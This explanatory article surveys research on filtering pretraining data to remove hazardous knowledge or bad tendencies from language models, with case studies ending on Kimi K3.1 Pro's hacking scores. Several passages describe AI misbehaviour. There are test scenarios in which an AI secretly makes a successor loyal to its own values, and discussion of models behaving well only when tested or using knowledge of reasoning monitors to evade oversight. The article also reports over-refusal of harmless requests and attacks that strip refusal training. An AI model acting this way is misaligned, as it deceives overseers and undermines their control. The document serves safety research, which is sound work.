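1.8 billion ÷ 84 = about 22 million parameters

By this estimate, the model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

The larger figure, a slowdown of 7,000, is less certain than it looks. By the same rule, the largest model in the series used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. The figure therefore seems to depend on extending the curve for unfiltered models below the sizes tested. It also doesn't estimate how much compute an attacker would need, because someone who wants to restore the missing medical knowledge can fine-tune the model on medical text, which takes far less compute than training it again.

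The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. That is encouraging for developers of large models, but the largest model tested was small by current standards. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a lot from the few passages the filter misses.

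### Exams and free answers

Loss on medical text also makes token filtering look more effective than it is, because a model that was never trained to produce medical words will give them low probabilities, whatever else it may have learned about medicine. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on questions. They first fine-tuned the models on about 122,000 multiple-choice examples so that unfamiliarity with the format would not lower their scores.

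Both the token-filtered and document-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one from the United States licensing exam. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the American questions and on the medical part of MMLU. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

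They also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer was correct, relevant and fluent. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 according to the paper's main text, but by a factor of up to 20 according to the chart's caption. The higher figure may describe the worse of the two token-filtered models, but the paper does not explain the difference, so the reduction can only be given as at least tenfold.

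In sample answers about how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also named food, but listed the wrong microbes. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal described it as a new kind of cell. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about temperatures, apparently because they interpreted "cold" as weather.

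Sometimes a filtered model gave a correct short answer but followed it with nonsense. The removal model answered that lung cancer can be cured, then recommended regular cleaning of the lungs. These models give confident but wrong answers about the filtered material instead of reliably declining, so a developer who wants them to decline has to train them to do so.

### How to label a token

Experts can sort papers into medical and non-medical, but nobody has a large collection of text in which experts have marked every medical word. Rathi and Radford therefore made their labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, and only a few are active on any one token.

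They used an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, based on the text that activates it, and another picked out the medical features. After discarding those with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 left.

A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at four standard deviations above their average. The label then spread to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and kept spreading until no more tokens qualified. In the diary sentence, "ibuprofen" and "fever" would probably pass the strict test, and "for her" might get its label from them. Spreading the label matters because knowledge is often contained in a phrase rather than a single word. For example, removing the instruction in "insert the catheter" requires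 removing "insert" as well as "catheter".

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over an entire training set would take too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a classifier that needs less. It had to use the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may be a medical or a computer security term and the word that shows which may come later. They trained two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left, and fitted a simple classifier to the combined internal activity of both. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the same kind of classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model O'Brien and colleagues used for their document filter.

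The document classifier had a higher F1 score, 0.94, but was the weaker filter. The two scores measure performance on different tasks. Even when a document classifier correctly identifies a page as mostly about medicine, removing the page also deletes its text on other subjects.

### How much wrong labels matter

The best token classifier still disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens in a test set that was half medical. To see how such errors affect filtering, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained new models on the resulting data. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. At high error rates, further errors made little difference, presumably because most of the benefit was already gone.

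Lowering the classifier's threshold partly compensates for poor labels. The filter then hides more medical tokens along with more harmless ones, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. But the stricter filters made the models worse at everything.

A developer may not need perfect labels for each token to begin with, which matters in fields where no sparse autoencoder has suitable features. Classifiers trained on coarse labels, where every token took the label of its sentence or document, produced filters that were only slightly worse. When the researchers trained a strong token classifier on the labels of a much weaker one, it became more accurate than the weaker one, though document classifiers trained this way got worse.

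Delaying loss masking until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer who filters only the later data loses most of the benefit.

Even a classifier that labelled every token about medicine correctly could miss tokens that make a model better at medicine, which are the ones the developer wants to remove. For example, a passage on general chemistry might help a model reason about drugs without mentioning any.

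### Steering a subject into weights that can be deleted

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to wrong labels. They let the model train on the target domain but try to confine what it learns from that domain to a small part of its weights, which they delete after training. Their method, selective gradient masking, builds on an earlier technique called gradient routing.

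A typical language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 attention heads and a few dozen of the several thousand hidden units before training. They then sort the training text into three groups and train on each differently.

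| Text | While the model reads it | Which weights it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target domain | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as harmless | The reserved weights are switched off | Only the other weights |
| Not confidently labelled | All weights are active | All weights |

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model can still work because it was trained on harmless text without using those weights.

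The method's main advantage is that it copes better than a document filter with target text the classifier missed. A filter leaves such text in the training set, and the model learns from it as from any other text. Under selective gradient masking, the reserved weights have already become good at the target domain, so an unlabelled document on the same subject tends to activate and change them most. Deleting those weights therefore also removes much of what the model learned from that document.

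Shilov and colleagues tested this with a model of 64 million parameters trained on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide a chosen share of the labels and measure the consequences exactly. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model that had trained on all the English and just 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The researchers call the ratio between these numbers leakage:

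965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 = 0.0067, or about 0.7%

With document filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns from every token the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words. In the second, harder experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. In the related subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered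 model but worse than the weakly filtered one. It apparently learned chemistry and medicine from the articles that the strict filter removed, but learned less of the biology in them than the weakly filtered model did.

Selective gradient masking slightly reduced general knowledge, by as much as wasting 5% or 6% of the training compute would. Both filters slightly improved it, because the training time they freed went to other articles. Filtering would therefore be the better choice for a developer with accurate labels, and a filter with perfect labels did perform better in the Spanish experiment. Selective gradient masking is attractive when labels are poor and the hazard is serious enough to justify the loss of general knowledge.

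This approach also gives the developer two models from one training run. The complete model could go to vetted researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. But someone could steal the complete model. Filtering the text instead avoids this risk because the developer never trains a complete model.

The evidence so far comes from very small models. Biology made up nearly 4% of the Wikipedia text, probably a much larger share than hazardous material has on the web. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, since their models were too weak for a test like WMDP. Their results show that the mechanism works, but not yet that it would work in a useful model.

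### Redacting, rephrasing and falsifying

A developer can also rewrite a hazardous passage instead of deleting it, which keeps more text for training. Whether the model still learns the hazardous facts depends on whether the rewrite keeps, changes or removes them. The following versions of a sentence about the Teton Dam show the difference.

| Version | Text | Can a model learn the true date from it? |
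|---|---|---|
| Original | The Teton Dam collapsed on 5 June 1976, after seeping water washed away soil inside it. | Yes |
| Redacted | A dam in Idaho collapsed in the 1970s. | No |
| Rephrased with a warning | Dam failures kill people, so we should discuss them with care. The Teton Dam collapsed on 5 June 1976, after seeping water washed away soil inside it. | Yes |
| Falsified | The Teton Dam collapsed on 12 March 1981, after an earthquake. | No |

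Redaction removes specific details from a document and keeps the rest. It is similar to token removal, except that an editor or a language model can replace the details with something vaguer so that the sentence still reads normally. As with every other filter, removing a date from one page does no good if the model reads it on another.

Rephrasing changes how a text presents its facts. The best-known example is *Safety Pretraining* by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). To make a model less inclined to produce harmful text, they scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite unsafe ones in educational formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They instructed it to explain why the subject is sensitive and to put a warning or some context before any difficult idea. The resulting collection has 100 billion tokens.

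Maini and colleagues meant this rewriting to preserve information. For instance, they want a model to know about the Holocaust and to present it as the atrocity it was. Their models did about as well on standard knowledge tests as models trained on the raw text, as one would expect if most facts survived. If a developer successfully rewrote a manual for a dangerous procedure in the same way, the new text would still contain the procedure, along with a warning.

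Rewriting can also remove facts unintentionally. One of the paper's examples is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which the model turned into a conversation between a child and a parent. The excerpt in the paper links lynchings to racism but leaves out the city and the year. A language model that rewrites billions of words will keep some details and drop others, so a developer who needs a particular fact removed or kept has to check for it.

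Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them again on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the refusal training. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time for the model trained on raw text, 43.8% for one trained only on pages with a score of 0, and 33.6% for one trained on those pages plus rewritten versions of pages with scores from 1 to 3. Rewriting therefore reduced compliance with harmful requests, while deletion alone did not, but a model can comply less often while knowing just as much.

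Falsifying goes furthest, because it is meant to replace the true fact with a wrong one. O'Brien and colleagues expected it to strengthen their biology filter, partly because a smaller experiment at Anthropic had succeeded with false documents. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers behind their filter in two ways. The "weak" version made changes that were meant to go unnoticed by a non-expert. The "strong" version changed the text radically and added many references to high-school cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the last phase of training.

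O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing advantage in adding the false documents to filtering. Models trained on them seemed slightly slower to learn the real biology when later fine-tuned on it, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of hazardous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents raised scores by making the models more familiar with the language of biology, which helped them guess the right option without knowing the answer. They also think the models did not learn the false claims because Claude rewrote each paper separately. If one document dates the Teton Dam's collapse to 1981 and another to 1968, a model has no single false date to learn. Documents that all made the same false claims might work better, but someone would have to write a consistent set of claims for a whole scientific field. Even if this worked, the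 model would confidently give legitimate users false answers, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge could at least learn to say that it does not know.

Glarou and Jaggi had more success when they trained the model against the true documents. They removed medical pages from the training set, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they ran one step in reverse on some of the removed pages, adjusting the weights to make the text less probable. In their largest model, this raised the loss on medical exam answers by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for document filtering alone, while the loss in biology rose by 0.59 instead of 0.44. The side effect was larger in their smallest model, where the loss in biology rose by 1.01 instead of 0.49. But a model trained this way has still processed the medical text, so its high loss could mean that it never learned the medicine or that it learned to avoid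 medical words. Exam scores alone are not enough to tell which.

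## Removing knowledge compared with removing bad behaviour

Most of the experiments so far tried to keep a subject, such as virology or medicine, out of a model. Developers also filter out text that might teach bad behaviour. For example, they remove pages full of insults so that the model won't insult people. The procedure is much the same, but filtering has worked better for subjects than for behaviour.

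### What a model knows and how it tends to act

A tendency, or propensity, is how a model is likely to respond when it could respond in several ways. For example, it may be inclined to flatter users or comply with harmful requests. We can tell a missing tendency from missing knowledge by what a user would have to add to the prompt to get the unwanted output. An instruction or a few examples can bring out a tendency, but if the model lacks knowledge, the user has to supply the facts.

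A recipe for puff pastry is clearly knowledge, while a toxic style is clearly a tendency. The recipe consists of quantities, temperatures and resting times, and a model that never read them can't produce them just because a user insists. A model that is polite by default already has the vocabulary to be rude, and will often be rude if a user asks.

Willingness to deceive is also a tendency. Any model trained on novels and court reports has learned what a lie is, so no realistic filter would leave it unable to lie. But a convincing lie requires some knowledge of what the listener can check, so filtering could make a model's lies less convincing without making the model more honest.

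A description of how developers test models is harder to classify. It is knowledge, because the details of a particular test can be as arbitrary as those of a recipe. But a developer would remove it to prevent bad behaviour, since a model that recognises a test could behave well during the test and badly the rest of the time.

Filtering should work better on precise knowledge, such as a recipe, than on a style, such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues point out that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, so a filter that finds those documents leaves the model little to learn from. A style doesn't depend on particular documents, because a model can learn rudeness from novels with cruel characters and news reports that quote threats, and most of the words in an insult also have innocent uses. Even if a filter removed all the rude passages, a user could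 put a few examples in the prompt for the model to imitate.

### Filtering out harmful text

O'Brien and colleagues drew this distinction to explain why their results seemed to conflict with those of two other groups. Maini and colleagues filtered and rewrote harmful web pages, while Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the amount of toxic text in training. In both projects, models trained on smaller amounts of harmful text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. Both groups suggested that a model may have to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of tendencies but not of precise knowledge.

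To test the idea, they attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter chat models. One had trained on unfiltered text and the other on text without toxic and harmful pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the chat model tried to comply and whether it succeeded. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance worked nearly as well against the filtered model as against the unfiltered one. When the researchers put examples of compliance in the prompt instead, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable. Circuit breaking did protect the models against these attacks.

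The result fits the hypothesis, but other differences between the experiments could also contribute to the contrast. The biology models were four times as large, had no chat training and were trained on data from a different filter, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them with exam questions instead of harmful requests. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one training set, filter a subject out of one and a style out of the other, and compare the models trained on them.

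In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a wider set of studies. They judge that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can protect a model durably, while filtering for toxicity or compliance with harmful requests does not. The second International AI Safety Report likewise judges that filtering works better on broad domains than on narrow behaviours. These opinions are not independent, since Casper and O'Brien led the biology experiment and Yoshua Bengio, the Safety Report's lead author, also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems*.

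Casper and colleagues also cite two results that the distinction between knowledge and tendencies doesn't explain. Filtering out niche scientific topics failed to give durable protection, and one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. The first result suggests that the breadth of the filtered topic also matters. A model trained on the rest of a field may infer one small part of it, or learn that part quickly from a few documents.

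### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Li and colleagues started from a finding by Longpre and colleagues (2023) that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. Developers seemed to have to choose between a toxic model and a less capable one. Li and colleagues suspected that this trade-off would change if developers also corrected the model after pretraining.

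They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25%, in steps of five percentage points. They then applied steering, which means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies toxic text and pushing the model's activity away from it while the model generates text.

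An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most toxic), using 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. The table's last column gives each model's error in predicting ordinary web text, which shows how much the steering damaged the model.

| Training text | Steering | Toxigen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
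| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model that had read 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same prediction error. Strong steering made it the least toxic but also did the most damage. Between the two rows with errors of 2.85 and 2.88, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen and slightly more toxic on the other set. The advantage of training on 4chan is therefore clearest with weak steering.

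Li and colleagues also found a benefit with direct preference optimisation, a kind of fine-tuning that uses pairs of better and worse answers. It lowered the Toxigen score to 38.86 for the clean model and 27.45 for the model trained on 10% 4chan text. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the two models' scores differed by less than two points. Steering became less effective again when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%.

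Li and colleagues' explanation concerns the way a model represents concepts. It can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of concept *i* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*

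Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so entanglement is 0 for a concept at right angles to all others and 1 for a concept that lies on the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, a pattern that was rare in training was more entangled than the rest, and it became less entangled when the researchers added examples of it. If toxic text is rare, the direction for toxicity probably overlaps with harmless concepts, and steering away from toxicity also damages those concepts. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that read the Olmo models' internal activity detected toxicity slightly better when the model had trained on 4chan.

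The method is riskier for open-weight models because anyone who runs one can leave out the steering. Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data is more toxic than the model trained without that data.

### Text about AI misbehaviour

A model might also pick up tendencies from training text about AI. The web contains many stories and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may write as if it were one of those systems when a developer tells it to act as an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the goals developers intended.

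Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters, using O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as the baseline. To train a filtered model, they removed documents that discussed AI or that portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, negatively. This removed 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of those in the final phase. For two other models, they kept all the text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

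They measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that each offer one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either give the successor the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the system's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations from the article questions but not from the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

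| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed a tendency considerably in this case. One reason may be that the filter targeted a recognisable subject, which made the task more like filtering out virology than filtering out rudeness. Adding good examples worked far better, and when Tice and colleagues combined the two methods, the result was about the same as with the good examples alone. They note that many of these examples describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model had read almost nothing about such decisions.

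The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker. On the article questions, the unfiltered model scored fairly close to the 50% expected from random choices, and adding more bad examples only brought it to about that level. The extra examples made no difference on the textbook questions.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that unwanted behaviour can be easier to correct if a model has been trained on more of it.

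With the good examples, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four points, though some of this may be chance variation, because the researchers trained each model only once. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do during a long task with real tools.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), recent research shows that changing pretraining data can build in strong safeguards against harmful tendencies as well as harmful capabilities. For tendencies, the studies it cites support rewriting text and adding good examples more strongly than filtering.

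Tice and colleagues still see a role for filtering out text that could help a model evade oversight, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A model could use that discussion to infer when someone is watching. Rathi and Radford expect their results with token filtering to extend to text about evaluations. This is plausible because such text contains specific facts, but neither group tested it.

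### Whether a model must know a danger to refuse it

A common objection to filtering is that a model has to know about a danger to recognise a dangerous request, so a model that has never read about poisons can't tell which questions about them to decline. Maini and colleagues' results give the objection some support, since their model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw text.

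Refusal matters less when the model lacks the hazardous facts, but the developer still needs some control over its answers. For example, the model could invent medical advice that hurts someone who believes it.

Rathi and Radford tested whether models trained on filtered data could learn to refuse. They fine-tuned their chat models to answer common health questions with a one-sentence refusal and general requests normally. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answers were refusals. They repeated the fine-tuning three times with different random seeds.

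| Filtering in pretraining | New health questions | New general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice as many refusals as the unfiltered model | No notable increase in refusals |
| Loss masking | Slightly fewer refusals than the unfiltered model | Few refusals |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more refusals than on general requests | Many mistaken refusals |

Token removal made the model easier to control, while document filtering made it refuse harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford conclude that token filtering makes this kind of training easier, but only removal did better than no filter. Loss masking left the model about as easy to train as the unfiltered one.

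They think the models learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model that has hardly seen any medical language can learn to refuse whenever such language appears, without knowing any medicine. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because a model trained on polite text has still seen most of the words that appear in toxic text and has to judge how someone is using them.

The explanation also fits the differences between the methods. Loss masking and document filtering let the model read more medical words than removal does, so those words are more familiar to it. Rathi and Radford did not directly test whether this explains the differences.

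Simple classifiers fitted to the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as those fitted to the unfiltered model's, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while still responding to those about neurology.

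A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar could also wrongly refuse harmless questions outside medicine. The general requests in the experiment were about ordinary subjects, on which the models had plenty of text to learn from. A question about an obscure language or a rare craft might look as unfamiliar as a medical one, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would answer it.

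## Whether dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge

A developer who filters out virology usually still wants the model to be good at cell biology, chemistry and statistics. Critics of filtering doubt that a very capable model can be good at those subjects and stay ignorant of virology, because hazardous procedures are applications of ordinary science. The inventors of a weapon had no manual for it and worked from the general knowledge of their time, so a model with the same knowledge and enough reasoning ability might reinvent it.

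### The reconstruction argument

Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

1. Dangerous knowledge follows from general science plus reasoning.
2. Capable models reason well enough to derive it.
3. So if a filter spares general science, a capable model can rebuild what the filter removed.
4. To prevent this, the developer must remove the general science too, and the model loses much of its value.

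Suppose a developer removes every document about dam failures but keeps the textbooks on soil and water. If a user asks what happens to a bank of loose earth when water seeps through it under pressure, the model can answer from the textbooks. Its answer roughly describes how the Teton Dam collapsed, although neither the question nor the answer mentions a dam.

The argument depends largely on what "follows from" means in the first premise. In principle, many facts about the physical world follow from physics, given unlimited computation. The second premise requires more than that, because the model has to complete the derivation with the knowledge and time it has.

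### Facts that need an experiment

How much filtered knowledge a model could rebuild depends on the kind of fact. Nobody can derive the date of the Teton Dam's collapse, but anyone who knows how water moves through soil can work out the general mechanism. Theory gives a plausible range for how fast a particular silt erodes, but engineers have to measure the actual rate.

Working laboratory procedures contain many measured facts of this sort. Imagine a harmless procedure with ten settings, such as temperatures and times, and five plausible values for each. General science rules out all but two values per setting:

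5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations without the science

2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations with it

Scientific knowledge rules out most combinations of the ten settings, but a thousand remain, and someone still has to find the right one in a document or by experiment. This takes about ten experiments if the settings can be tested one at a time, but it may take hundreds if only the finished product shows whether all ten were right. A model with no laboratory can't run any of these experiments, however well it reasons.

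Computer security differs from biology because a program's flaws follow from its code. A model given the code has, in principle, everything it needs to find the flaws, and it can test an attack by running the program. A filter can remove descriptions of known attacks, but it can't remove the ability to read code without ruining the model for programming. The reconstruction argument should therefore be stronger for hacking than for biology. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined abilities, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other.

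### What models rebuild in practice

*Connecting the Dots* by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) is the best-known evidence that models can combine scattered hints. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without having the distances in its context or writing out any reasoning. In another, a model trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could state the function connecting them. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex structures.

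This is a problem for filtering because each distance is harmless on its own and would pass any filter. But the model already knew about Paris from pretraining, so the fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to it, which is easier than discovering something unknown from hints. If a filter had removed every mention of Paris, the model could have used the distances to locate a point on the map, but not to learn what is there.

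Casper and colleagues cite later work on the same ability but still consider it an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved. The clearest sign that they might comes from Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models. The larger ones still did better on viral proteins than the smaller ones, though size helped them much less than it helped unfiltered models.

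There is also some evidence against the second premise. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied the risks of OpenAI's gpt-oss before its release. They remark that many harmful abilities come more from combining knowledge about the world than from reasoning. One of their tests, TroubleshootingBench, comes close to isolating the knowledge people gain from lab work. Biologists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols that they had used and that were not online, introduced errors, and asked what had gone wrong. The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as good at biology as they could, giving it web browsing and training data aimed at troubleshooting protocols. It became very capable at written questions but still fell short of human experts at finding the errors in protocols.

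That result dates from August 2025, and models have since become much better at reasoning, so it doesn't establish a lasting limit. No published filtering experiment appears to test the second premise directly, because the filtered models were small and had no training in long chains of reasoning. A direct test would train a large reasoning model on filtered text and then ask it to derive the missing information.

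### Why small models may mislead

Rathi and Radford found that, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens from the training data held back larger models more than smaller ones. If capable models fill in gaps by reasoning, filtering should affect larger models less, so at those sizes reasoning evidently didn't make up for the missing text.

There are several reasons to doubt that the trend continues. The most capable open-weight model in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* is in the class of about 3 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest model. Bigger models also tend to learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether they therefore need increasingly thorough filtering. Finally, Rathi and Radford measured how well models predict medical text, which may not indicate much about how well a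 model trained to reason would solve a medical problem.

Even if the trend did continue, it would describe the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin. Danger depends on what the filtered model can do, and that can grow while the gap widens. A rough calculation shows how much room there is. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, put the computation for the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. We can divide this by the 7,000-fold slowdown that Rathi and Radford estimated for token removal, and compare the result with the training of O'Brien and colleagues' models, using the standard estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token:

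5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 7,000 = about 7 × 10²²

6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens = about 2.3 × 10²²

On these numbers, a filtered model of the largest size would predict medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with three times as much computation as O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. With the 30-fold slowdown of document filtering, it would match an unfiltered model trained with about 700 times as much. Both estimates assume a constant slowdown, but in the experiments the slowdown grew with model size. The estimates are probably too pessimistic about filtering if that growth continues and too optimistic if it reverses.

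### OpenAI's negative result

Wallace and colleagues also report the best-known failure of filtering in a commercial model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half.

To test whether reducing the biology data had made a difference, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The two score about the same on general science and mathematics tests, but OpenAI hadn't reduced o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better at biology. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same training mixture as for gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. The two models did about equally well on the biology tests. Wallace and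 colleagues conclude that filtering did not bring easy safety gains, though they add that an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology either.

Removing half of the documents is a weak intervention, however. A fact that appears in forty documents will usually still appear in about twenty. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model that saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 still stored half as much knowledge, so a twofold cut should reduce what a model stores by far less.

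The two models also differ in more than their biology data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that data. It doesn't isolate the effect of the biosecurity filter either, because the difference Wallace and colleagues describe between the models is the halving of the biology datasets. They mention that putting the filtered documents back might improve gpt-oss further, but they didn't try it. Their result is good evidence that reducing the data on a subject achieves little, but weak evidence about the effect of removing the subject entirely.

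### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, gave figures on hacking from a much larger model with and without filtering. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found security texts and exercises in finding software flaws in both its mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot removed this material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

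The Indian Express reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and that a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. Colville reported in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, a November 2026 newsletter on Chinese AI, that its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33. An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, also gives Moonshot's results on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

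One figure in the table, Kimi K3's ExploitBench score, comes from a different source. The British and American government institutes that test AI models measured it, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported it in July.

| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 32% (government test) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 74.7% |
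| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% | Not reported |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | Not reported | 100% |

We can read the effect of filtering on the internal test in two ways. Filtering doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3:

90.5 − 33 = 57.5 points gained without filtering

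81.0 − 33 = 48 points gained with filtering

9.5 ÷ 57.5 = 17% of the gain lost

The second reading matters more to someone worried about what people can do with the model. Colville says Moonshot concluded that better programming data had improved the model's hacking in general. He infers that filtering slows such gains but doesn't stop them as long as general coding ability keeps improving.

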